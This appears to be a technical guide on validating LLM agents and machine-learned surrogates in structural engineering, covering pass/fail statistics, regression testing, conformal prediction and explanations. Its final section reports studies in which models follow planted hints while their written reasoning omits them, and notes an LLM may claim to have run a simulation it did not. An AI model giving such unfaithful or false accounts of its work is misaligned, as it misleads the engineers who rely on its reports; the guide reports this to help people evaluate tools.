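Three runs per problem are common in the experiments on engineering agents. If all three pass, they support a reliability of only about 37% on that problem. The tool may be much more reliable than that, but it would take more runs to show it.

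The method is much older than LLMs. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews it under the name "success run", and Jose (2023) calls it one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass/fail testing. Jose rearranges the formula to give the number of passes, n, needed to show reliability R with confidence C, which is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). Showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22 passes.

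The formula holds only if the runs are independent, which they may not be if the tool is repeatable. If a firm runs an LLM with greedy decoding in a batch-invariant mode and sends it the same request 59 times, it will get the same file 59 times, so the 59 passes count as only one. The firm would need 59 different requests, drawn at random from the work the tool will do. Runs of a variable tool are also not independent if the agent can remember its earlier answers, so each run should start in a fresh session.

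A good tool can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. A tool with a true reliability of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 runs in a row.

### When some runs fail

Suppose the agent gets 9 runs out of 10 right. Its observed reliability is 90%, but a considerably worse tool could have been lucky. The exact method, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes for small samples, is to find the reliability at which 9 or more passes would happen only 5% of the time:

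10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.61, so 9 passes in 10 runs support a reliability of about 61%. You can find p by trial and error in a spreadsheet.

The Wilson method avoids the trial and error. With p̂ for the observed share of passes and z = 1.645 for a one-sided limit at 95% confidence, its lower limit is:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 passes in 10 runs, the Wilson method gives a lower limit of 65%. The exact method tends to be slightly too cautious, while the Wilson method is closer to the stated confidence on average. Lu recommends exact or Bayesian methods below about 20 to 40 tests, whereas Arawjo's simulations favour Wilson for pass/fail results from 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15. The exact limit seems the better choice for an acceptance test because its errors are on the safe side, but it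 would be better still to do more than ten runs.

A firm can allow some failures if it plans a longer test. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the numbers of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and the same calculation gives the figures for 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed, 90% confidence | Runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
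| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |

With 153 runs and three allowed failures, the tool with 99% reliability passes about 93% of the time instead of 55%, and a tool with 95% reliability still passes less than 5% of the time.

The firm has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 59 runs but extends the test to 93 after one failure, a tool that is exactly 95% reliable has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.9% to 7.5%.

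In Lu's example, 17 passes in 20 are not enough to disprove a claimed reliability of 95%, but they don't establish it either. If 17 passes were enough for acceptance, an instrument that worked only 80% of the time would pass 41% of such tests. The lower confidence limit for 17 in 20 is about 66%, so a buyer who wants evidence of 95% reliability should require the lower limit to be at least 95%.

### Unreliable runs and unreliable cases

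Two very different tools can both average 90% over ten cases. One gets each case right in 90% of runs, while the other gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong in every run.

| Measure | Every case right 90% of the time | Nine cases always right, one always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in three runs | 99.9% | 90% |
| Right in all three runs | 72.9% | 90% |
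| Majority of five runs is right | 99.1% | 90% |

Taking the majority answer from five independent runs removes nearly all of the variable tool's errors, because at least three runs have to fail before the majority is wrong. Voting does not help the other tool, and it can even lower accuracy. If a tool gets a case right in only 40% of runs and makes the same mistake in the others, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

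Running each case once cannot distinguish cases the tool always solves from those it solves only sometimes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never, which is also a good way to organize the results of an acceptance test. Cases in the "sometimes" group need more runs, clearer requests or a vote across several outputs. Those in the "never" group need a different tool or a narrower intended use.

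The share of cases a tool solves in only some runs depends on the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI methods for finding the root cause of faults, with three runs per case. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the benefit was in reliability. With Luna, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three passes and another solved between 66% and 71%, so someone who ran each agent once could easily have picked the wrong one.

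### Six failures in 440 runs

Counting runs as if they were cases can make a test look much stronger than it is. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* reports six non-compliant designs in 440 runs of a system that sent code violations back to an LLM for repair. That is a failure rate of 1.4%, with an upper limit of 2.7% if the runs were independent.

The study ran each of 44 cases ten times, and six of the 440 runs failed, a rate of 1.4%. All six failures were among the 90 frame runs, so the failure rate for frames was 6.7%. That is the relevant rate for an engineer who designs frames. The overall rate is low mainly because the study included so many easy beams.

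The paper doesn't give the split of the six failures behind the 6.7% between the nine frames. If six frames failed once each, each of them complied in nine runs out of ten, and a second attempt would nearly always work. If one frame had all six failures, it complied in only four runs out of ten and probably needs a new layout.

McNemar's test, one of the paper's statistics, suggests that the single frame had most or all of the six failures. The test compares two versions of a system on the same cases and counts only the cases whose result changed. If the versions are equally good, a changed case is as likely to have got worse as better. The paper reports a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison with and without feedback, which is 2 × 0.5¹⁸, the exact result if 18 cases improved and none got worse. But 19 cases failed without feedback (four continuous beams, six trusses and nine frames),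 so one case seems to have still counted as a failure after the repairs. That case was probably the frame, although it isn't clear how the researchers reduced ten runs to one verdict.

This would fit the paper's explanation that poor layouts were the cause, since at a temperature of 0 the same frame would probably start from much the same layout each time.

If one of the nine frames was at fault, the other eight complied in every run, and the lower limit for the share of similar frames that would do so is about 57%. The beams and trusses look better, having passed all 350 runs. The lower limit would be 99.1% if those runs were independent, but they cover only 35 cases, which lowers it to 92%. Even 92% is generous, because the cases are variations on a few standard shapes, not a random sample of real projects.

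Geng and colleagues report an accuracy "exceeding 90% across all cases" for their frame models. But they ran each case ten times, and even ten passes support a reliability of only 74% for that frame. Their SAP2000 files were correct in all 200 runs, which would support 98.5% if the runs were independent, but 86% if each of the 20 frames counts as one trial. The five OpenSees failures were each on a different frame, so rerunning or voting would probably help.

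In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write system models in SysMLv2, a text language for describing engineering systems. A checking program accepted all 604 final models. The formula gives a lower limit of 99.5% for 604 passes, but the models came from 151 requests, each given to four LLMs, and 151 passes support a limit of 98%. The software sent each model back for repair until the checker found no errors, so the result applies only to acceptance by the checker, which could pass a model of the wrong system.

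### When the runs agree

A firm usually has no reference answer, but it can run the tool several times and see whether the answers agree. *CliniCARE-Bench* splits this agreement into two parts, the share of cases where every run is correct and the share where every run gives the same wrong answer. Without a reference answer, the firm can't tell the two apart. For example, if a request leaves out the supports of the 6 m beam and the LLM treats the ends as clamped in all five runs, the firm gets 3.8 mm every time, even if the ends are not clamped.

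Agreement between runs is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four LLMs ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. When an agent took at most two different routes over its ten runs on a question, 82–87% of its answers were correct. With four or more routes, this fell to 41–65%. Some of the gap arises because easy questions produce both agreement and correct answers. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between agreement and correctness remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

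Filtering answers by agreement worked better than majority voting. Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because the agents' errors were systematic. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy for three of the models, compared with 74–82% for single runs, but the agents answered only 54–62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%.

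Even for the models that benefited, roughly one unanimous answer in eight was still wrong. The agents were consistent and wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions, and rerunning them would not have exposed those errors. Some of these were correct answers that the automatic marking rejected because of their wording. Claude was more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B, but 61% of its errors were consistent ones, compared with 25% of Llama's. All four models have since been superseded, so the percentages will have changed. Still, if a model's random errors become rarer, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones it repeats.

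The models' stated confidence was a poorer guide to wrong answers than disagreement was. Mehta measured how often each signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Disagreement did so 65–74% of the time, and stated confidence 48–55%.

The usefulness of repeated runs also depends on what the firm compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined 1,140 runs of office tasks such as searching email and booking meetings. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so exact text comparison is not a useful check. Agents that called the same tools in the same order were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for agents whose sequences varied more. Differences in the values they passed to the tools did not predict errors.

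Engineers should not apply that last finding to structural work. An email search for "alice" instead of "Alice" finds the same messages, but entering a load of 20 kN instead of 20 kN per metre changes the deflection by a factor of six, even when the sequence of tool calls is the same. An engineer should compare the supports, loads, materials and limits in the solver files from each run. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, so those steps are a sensible place to start looking.

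Before relying on agreement between runs, a firm has to measure how often the agreed answers are right in its own work. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes using cases with known answers to certify how reliable a tool's most frequent answer is. The firm can use its acceptance set for the same purpose. If 50 of the cases got unanimous answers and only 47 of those were right, unanimous answers still need the other checks.

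### After an update

A new model, a reworded prompt or a new release of the agent's software can change the results, so the firm has to run the acceptance set again after each such change. The provider's own tests cannot replace this step. Angermeir and colleagues point out that OpenAI uses benchmarks to limit the harm from model updates, but that these benchmarks cannot cover the variety of tasks people use the models for.

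The overall score is not enough to measure reliability, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token at a time. On three sets of questions, one model's accuracy varied across number formats with a standard deviation of less than a quarter of a percentage point, yet its answers to individual questions changed. The study doesn't cover ordinary LLMs, but gains and losses can cancel in any test set.

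The firm should therefore compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version of the beam agent passed 92 of 93 cases, and the new one passes 87. If the firm looks only at the totals, a fall this large would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But if the paired results show that five cases went from pass to fail and none went the other way, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, by the coin-toss argument. The comparison also identifies the five cases to examine. The firm should rerun them several times on both versions, since a case that used to pass in four runs out of five may have failed this time by chance.

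Detecting smaller changes takes many runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. That agrees with the standard formula if the old version's reliability is already known to be 90%. If the firm has to measure both versions, it needs about 217 runs of each. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with an expensive agent. Sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks, whereas extending a failed test on impulse does not.

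Bhardwaj also allows a verdict of "inconclusive", and the firm needs to decide beforehand what it will do after each verdict. For the beam agent, the rules might be:

- If the new version makes a serious error, such as approving a beam that is too weak, withdraw it at once.
- If it fails more than one of the 93 cases, the number the original test allowed, withdraw it.
- If it stays within the allowance but fails a case that the old version always passed, keep the old version in use, or check every output by hand, until further runs settle the matter.

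The new version in the example failed six cases, so the second rule would remove it whatever the paired test showed. With a hosted service, the old version may no longer be available, and the firm then has to go back to working without the tool. Running a few of the cases every week is also worthwhile, since the provider may change something without notice.

### Keeping the test cases private

A model's training data may include the answers to a published test. The 44 cases in the repair study are public, along with the code and results, so a model trained after their release might do well on them partly from memory. A firm should therefore not accept a tool based on a public benchmark. It can write its own cases, or at least change the numbers in existing ones and recalculate the answers. If a tool gets the textbook 6 m beam right but a 7.3 m beam wrong, it has probably memorized the textbook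 answer.

People can leak the answers too, by adjusting a tool until it passes. The repair study tried 33 awkward requests, such as ambiguous or contradictory ones, and three failed at first. After the researchers fixed the causes, all 33 passed. They were right to fix them, but the second result no longer measures how the system handles new requests. Taken at face value, 33 passes support a reliability of at least 91%, while the original 30 in 33 support only 78%. A firm that improves its prompts this way should keep some test cases out of tuning and replace them once people start fixing the failures they reveal.

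## Validating surrogate models that stand in for simulation

Rerunning a surrogate model on the same input reveals little about its accuracy, because it normally gives the same answer. A firm has to test it on many different designs, and the surrogate's measured accuracy can vary greatly depending on which designs the firm picks. Many firms face this choice. In SimScale's survey, 92% of engineering leaders reported using surrogates in 2025, though only 8% used them extensively.

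### How training leaves gaps

To build a surrogate for floor beams, a developer might run a solver on 1,000 beams with spans from 3 m to 8 m and various loads and IPE sections. Training software then compares a neural network's predictions with the solver's results and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the differences.

The network never receives the deflection formula, so many different sets of numbers inside it can match the solver on the 1,000 beams and still give different deflections for a 12 m beam. A surrogate built from decision trees, which sort designs with tests such as "is the span over 7.5 m?", ignores differences in span above its highest span threshold. For the 12 m beam, it would return roughly the figure for an 8 m beam, 61 mm, instead of the correct 308 mm.

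In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating needs of buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25%, then tested them on buildings with a ratio of 40%. Two tree-based models predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned for 25%, while the correct average was 25.4.

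A surrogate can also lack an input for something that never varied in its training data. If all 1,000 beams had ends that rotate freely, the developer had no reason to make the supports an input. An engineer who uses the surrogate for a 6 m beam with clamped ends will then get a deflection of about 19.3 mm, five times the correct 3.8 mm, even though the span, load and section are all within the training range.

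### Error against the solver and against the real beam

Developers usually compare a surrogate with the solver that produced its training data. The error that matters in use is the difference from the real beam, which has two parts:

surrogate − measurement = (surrogate − solver) + (solver − measurement)

Suppose the surrogate predicts 19.3 mm, the solver gives 19.2 mm, and a load test on the real beam measures 20.5 mm:

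19.3 − 20.5 = 0.1 − 1.3 = −1.2 mm

The surrogate is slightly closer to the measurement than the solver is, but only because its error relative to the solver happens to have the opposite sign to the solver's error. On another beam, the two errors could add up. More solver runs can reduce only the surrogate's error relative to the solver, because the surrogate also reproduces the solver's error.

Either the surrogate's error relative to the solver or the solver's own error can be larger. *AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogates on simulated air flow around cars, aircraft and other shapes. The best surrogate's velocities differed from the solver's by an average of 8.2% of the inlet speed. Making the solver's mesh 1.5 times finer changed its velocities by only 1.4%. For those flows, the surrogate's error is much larger than the solver's mesh error, though the study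 did not measure how far the solver's equations are from reality.

### Comparing the solver with a measurement

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, gives a method for the second part, and the method works equally well for a beam. It starts with the comparison error, E, which is the simulation result minus the measurement:

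E = 19.2 − 20.5 = −1.3 mm

The model may not be responsible for all of this difference. As *Verification and Validation* (2021), a paper on turbulence simulation, explains, numerical errors, uncertain inputs and the experiment itself also contribute. Suppose the standard uncertainties, which are the typical sizes of these errors, are 0.2 mm for the mesh, 0.8 mm for the inputs and 0.5 mm for the measurement. (An uncertainty of 4% in the load would account for the 0.8 mm.) If the three are independent, the validation uncertainty is:

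u_val = √(0.2² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = √0.93 ≈ 0.96 mm

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model's own error lies within E ± 2u_val with 95% probability, which here is between −3.2 and +0.6 mm. The range includes zero, so the result is consistent with an accurate model, but also with one that underestimates the deflection by 3.2 mm. An engineer designing a similar beam should therefore allow for a deflection of up to 22.4 mm, which would meet a limit of 24 mm but not one of 20 mm.

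*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates a model's accuracy and is not a pass/fail exercise. If it were used as one, less precise measurements would make a model easier to pass. With a measurement uncertainty of 5 mm, u_val would be about 5.1 mm, and even a poor model would agree with the test "within the uncertainty".

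The calculation also helps an engineer plan a better test. Most of the 0.96 mm comes from the load, so weighing the load more accurately would help most. If that cut the input uncertainty to 0.3 mm and E stayed the same, the range would be −2.5 to −0.1 mm. The engineer would then have good reason to look for something missing from the model, such as shear deformation, which the standard formula ignores and which adds about 0.4 mm to this beam's deflection.

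According to ASME, the standard covers accuracy at a specified validation point, where the simulation reproduces the conditions of an actual experiment, such as one loaded beam. ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026), which now calls the standard VVUQ 20, lists a companion, VVUQ 20.1, for combining several measured quantities or locations. The portfolio lists no standard specifically for machine-learned surrogates.

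To apply the comparison to a surrogate, an engineer could add the surrogate's typical error against the solver as a fourth term under the square root. An error of 0.3 mm would raise u_val only slightly, to 1.01 mm, while an error of 2 mm would raise it to 2.2 mm. This works only if the surrogate's errors scatter around zero. If its predictions are always too low, the engineer should correct for that first.

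### Testing the surrogate against the solver

A firm that wants to use the beam surrogate could proceed as follows, with more test designs if a wrong decision would do more harm:

1. State the permitted range, for example single-span steel beams with IPE sections, spans of 3 m to 8 m and uniform loads. Include whatever never varied in training, such as ends that rotate freely.
2. Keep whole design families out of training and test on those.
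3. Report the worst error as well as the average, and identify the design that produced it.
4. Check conserved quantities.
5. Have software reject any input outside the range.
6. Send rejected designs to the solver.

The second step matters because a random split puts near-copies of the test designs into the training data. A surrogate trained on beams of 6.0 m and 6.2 m will probably do well at 6.1 m. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, rebuilt a published model that predicts droplet size in microfluidic devices, which handle liquids in very narrow channels. The model's average error was 5.3% with random splits and 11.0% on results from other publications.

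An average can hide a few very bad predictions. If a surrogate is 0.1 mm out on 198 beams and 10 mm out on two, its average error is only 0.2 mm. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, warn that a model with a low average error can still fail on particular cars, or around wheels and sharp edges. In Sharpe and colleagues' main test, the best surrogate predicted 98% of the 515 flows more accurately than assuming the same air speed everywhere. For the other 2%, about ten flows, it was no better than that crude assumption.

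Conservation checks, such as comparing the support forces with the load, take little computation and are worth running on every prediction because an ordinary network isn't guaranteed to pass them. *NeuroForge* (2026) measured how badly predicted flows violated the governing equations and found that this helped show where a prediction was wrong. However, further correction steps reduced the actual error while increasing the violation, so the measure was a poor guide to fixing the prediction. The check also relied on the surrogate's own prediction of turbulence, so an error in that prediction affected the check.

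Checking each input against its training range does not detect unfamiliar combinations of inputs. The check would reject a 12 m beam if all the training beams were shorter, but it would accept an 8 m beam with the smallest section and the heaviest load, even if no training beam came close to that combination. A distance score, which measures how far a design is from the known ones, can catch some of these cases. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) tested such a score on 12,000 boundary and extreme designs and found 7,163 of them in its "distant" group. Rejecting only that group would have let the other 40% through.

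A distance score cannot detect a change in something that is not an input, such as the clamped ends. Before December, Lawal and colleagues trained models to correct a cheap air-quality sensor, then used them through the winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any one input, but the season and the ageing of the sensor had changed how the readings related to actual air quality. Zhang found that no statistic calculated without new measurements could certify an individual design. A firm should therefore also send a random sample of accepted designs to the solver, and occasionally compare the solver with a physical test.

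### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Some surrogates estimate their own uncertainty, which could help a firm decide which designs to send back to the simulation. A Gaussian process, for example, assumes that similar designs give similar results, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity decreases with the distance between designs. For each design it returns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which give a 95% interval of μ ± 1.96σ. The interval is narrow near the training designs and widens further away.

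How fast the prediction interval widens depends on the kernel, and the training data contain no information about which kernel suits designs outside their range. When Lawal and colleagues extrapolated to higher ship speeds, one kernel's intervals contained every correct value but were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the data. The kernels that did best on the training data gave narrower intervals that contained only 80% of the correct values.

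An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that start training from different random numbers. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. But they can agree on a wrong answer. For example, five networks trained only on beams with free ends would all give about 19.3 mm for the clamped beam. On the most unfamiliar cases in Lawal and colleagues' tests, an ensemble's 95% intervals contained the correct value only 60% of the time. The intervals tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so a firm could use their widths to choose which designs to simulate first, without relying on the stated 95%.

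### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction. Suppose the firm sets aside 99 beams that played no part in training, runs both the solver and the surrogate on them, and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the rule that Jia and colleagues use selects the error at position k, rounding up if necessary:

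k = (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 mm, the interval extends 0.4 mm on either side of the prediction, so a prediction of 19.3 mm has an interval of 18.9 to 19.7 mm.

The rule works because the error for a new beam of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The firm does not need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

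The 90% is an average over all designs. The interval might contain the solver's result for 97% of short beams and only 70% of long ones. Its half-width also depends on which 99 beams the firm happened to pick, so the true coverage, meaning the share of future beams whose solver result falls inside the interval, would usually be between about 84% and 95%. Because the firm calibrated the interval against the solver, it applies only to the solver's result. In the example, it contains the solver's 19.2 mm but not the measured 20.5 mm.

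Calibration can improve a surrogate's prediction intervals. Jia and colleagues trained a network to predict 90% intervals for the drag of cars, but on average these contained only 82.4% of the correct values. Conformal calibration raised this to 88.4%. They then trained five versions of the network, each without a fifth of the 400 training cars, and pooled the errors on the cars left out. Calibrating with these pooled errors raised coverage on the 50 test cars from 84% to 94%.

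### When a new design family breaks the guarantee

The argument about the 100 positions requires exchangeability, meaning that the 99 calibration cases and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) gives the usual way to meet this condition, which is to draw the new case from the same distribution as the others.

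Suppose the firm starts designing tapered beams, but all 99 calibration beams had a constant section. If the surrogate is off by about 5 mm on every tapered beam, the new error will nearly always be the largest of the 100. The interval will still be ±0.4 mm, so it will miss almost every time.

Several studies have measured such losses. The table gives coverage for Zhang's droplets, the glider wings and Lawal and colleagues' seven engineering data sets. For those seven sets, it shows the best of the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

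| Data | Unfamiliar cases | Target | Coverage, familiar cases | Coverage, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet size | Results from other publications | 90% | 91.0% | 55.1% |
| Glider wings | Boundary and extreme designs | 95% | 94.7% | 73.8% |
| Seven engineering data sets | Conditions beyond or unlike the training data | 95% | 96% | 75% |

Even wide prediction intervals can miss the correct value too often when a model is applied to data unlike its training set. In *SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the strength of steel, 90% intervals for a steel family held out of training were 385 MPa wide on average and still missed 24% of the correct values. When the researchers held out an entire data source instead, coverage fell 52.4 percentage points short of the target.

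Exchangeability can also fail when calibration readings come from the same machines as the training readings. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines from many readings per engine. When the training and calibration sets shared engines, the calibration errors were misleadingly small. One method's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and in its worst group from 90% to 78%. A firm with repeated measurements of the same machines should therefore assign all of a machine's readings to either training or calibration.

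If the new designs overlap with the old ones and the physics is unchanged, the firm can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new designs. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) explains how this restores the guarantee. Without overlap, there are no suitable cases to weight. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the weighted method gave no finite interval for 98% of the cases on the five data sets that required extrapolation. This is the right result, but if the firm has to run the solver for nearly every case, the surrogate saves hardly any time.

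### From weak baselines to harder tests

Published figures have often overstated the accuracy and speed of surrogates. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations and claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) compared their model with a weak baseline, meaning a conventional method that was not a fair competitor. They also found that negative results often went unreported.

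Test sets have since become more demanding. A competition on wing sections, described in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025), added 496 test cases with Reynolds numbers absent from training. (The Reynolds number combines speed, size and viscosity, and largely determines how a fluid flows.) *BlendedNet++* (2025), which presents a data set of aircraft shapes, compared five models under the same conditions and cited calls to keep test shapes out of the training data. But *PhysicsBench* (2026) found that developers typically report each model's results on their own data, using their own measures of success.

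A fair speed comparison between a surrogate and a conventional solver must be made at similar accuracy, which harder test sets alone don't ensure. If the surrogate has an error of 8%, it should be compared with a solver using a mesh coarse enough to give a similar error, and that solver may also be fast.

Sharpe and colleagues' *AeroZoo* is one of the most thorough new tests. It has 3,815 flows covering seven families of shapes in eight kinds of enclosure, such as an open box or a tunnel. Leaving some shape families out of training hardly changed the best surrogate's error on them. The error rose 1.8 times when the highest Reynolds numbers were left out, and 3.8 to 8.4 times when certain enclosures or arrangements of inlets and outlets were. On the unseen enclosures, the surrogate was less accurate than simply assuming uniform flow. A developer who had split the data only by shape would have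 missed this weakness, so a firm should also hold out some supports, loads and other operating conditions from training.

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) applied surrogates trained on one family of cars to four other vehicle data sets. One surrogate's error in surface pressure was 0.042 on its own family and 0.73 to 1.04 on the others, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere scores 1. The vehicles differed in shape, but the other data sets also came from different solvers, turbulence models, scales and air speeds, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the loss was due to shape.

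### Adapting a surrogate to a new family

A few new solver runs can make a surrogate usable again. Further training on ten simulations from one of the new data sets cut the same surrogate's error on that set from 1.02 to 0.20, but raised its error on the original cars from 0.042 to 0.35. Mixing some of the old simulations into the training kept the error on the original cars to 0.096, with the same accuracy on the new cars.

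Starting from an existing surrogate does not always help. With ten new simulations, training it further gave better results than training a new one from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Similarity of shape was a poor predictor of whether the earlier training would help. The sport utility vehicles were closer in shape to the original cars than two sets of simplified test bodies were, yet they gained no more from the earlier training than one of those sets.

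The number of new cases needed also depends on what has changed. In Zhang's tests, 20 measurements brought the error down to no more than 1.25 times its level in development for 90% of new laboratories but only 40% of new devices. A firm that adapts its beam surrogate to tapered beams should hold back some of the new solver runs for testing and recalibrate the intervals. It should also repeat the tests on ordinary beams before anyone uses the surrogate for them again.

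## Explanations and provenance displays: what they show and whether they help

Engineers often want to know why a surrogate or an LLM gave a particular result. Software offers four different things called explanations, and each answers a different question. Suppose a tool has picked an IPE 330 for the 6 m beam, with a deflection of 13.7 mm against the client's limit of 15 mm.

| What the tool shows | Question it answers | Example | How it can mislead |
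|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute to the model's output? | "Load 7.1 mm, span 7.5 mm" | It describes the model, including the model's errors |
| Written reasons | What justification does the LLM give? | "The IPE 300 was too flexible" | Something else may have determined the answer |
| Cited sources | Where can the reader look this up? | "Client's brief, clause 4.2" | The source may not support the claim, or may not apply |
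| Record of executed steps | What did the software do? | The solver's input file and log | Every step may have run correctly on the wrong problem |

The record is useful only if it comes from the software that ran the steps. An LLM can also write that it ran a simulation, but that statement belongs with the written reasons rather than in the record.

### Dividing a deflection between load and span

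A feature attribution divides a model's output, or a change in it, among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payout among players who earned it together.

The division isn't obvious when inputs multiply each other, as load (w) and span (L) do in a beam's deflection. The deflection is proportional to wL⁴, so the constants can be left out for now. If the load rises from 10 to 20 kN per metre and the span from 5 to 6 m, wL⁴ rises from 10 × 625 = 6,250 to 20 × 1,296 = 25,920, an increase of 19,670.

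Changing the load first adds 6,250, and changing the span then adds 13,420. Changing the span first adds only 6,710, and changing the load then adds 12,960. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley method takes the average:

load: (6,250 + 12,960) / 2 = 9,605

span: (6,710 + 13,420) / 2 = 10,065

The two shares add to 19,670. With the constants for an IPE 300 restored, the deflection rises from 4.6 mm to 19.2 mm, and the method assigns 7.1 mm of the rise to the load and 7.5 mm to the span. Ten inputs would have 1,024 combinations of old and new values, so software often evaluates only a sample of them. When it does, the attribution may vary slightly between runs.

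An inaccurate model produces an equally tidy attribution. The program that treats 20 kN as the total load starts at 0.9 mm, adds 1.3 mm for the load and 1.0 mm for the span, and arrives at 3.2 mm. An engineer who knew that the span should count for slightly more than the load might notice that here it counts for less. But if a program makes every beam ten times too stiff, the shares are still correct, at 49% for the load and 51% for the span.

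The shares also depend on the starting point. If the first beam had already carried 20 kN per metre, the load would get a share of zero, though it still affects the deflection. An input that the surrogate lacks, such as whether the ends are clamped, can't get a share.

Standard explanation methods also handle correlated inputs in engineering problems badly, according to Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. Long beams usually have deep sections, so a surrogate's training data may include hardly any long, shallow ones. The Shapley method still combines the new span with the old section, and it uses whatever the surrogate predicts for that combination.

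Palar and colleagues see attributions as a way to diagnose a surrogate, for instance by checking whether its overall trends are physically realistic. This seems a better use than justifying a single result. If longer spans reduce the predicted deflection, the developer has found a fault, whereas a sensible-looking attribution for one beam does very little to show that its predicted deflection is correct.

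### Whether written reasons match what determined the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways an LLM's written reasoning can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the LLM writes steps to justify an answer that was already fixed. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

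*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that LLM explanations may not be faithful, because an LLM generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, sometimes for the worse.

Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 test of this kind by Yanda Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

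*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. They averaged 53.9% for hints that played on the model's tendency to agree with people. Keyword searches found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same replies gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

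An engineer can give the LLM a hint by accident. If the request ends with "I make it about 12 mm", the LLM may shift its answer towards 12 mm and then justify the figure with a calculation that leaves out the suggestion. It is better for engineers to keep their own estimates out of the request.

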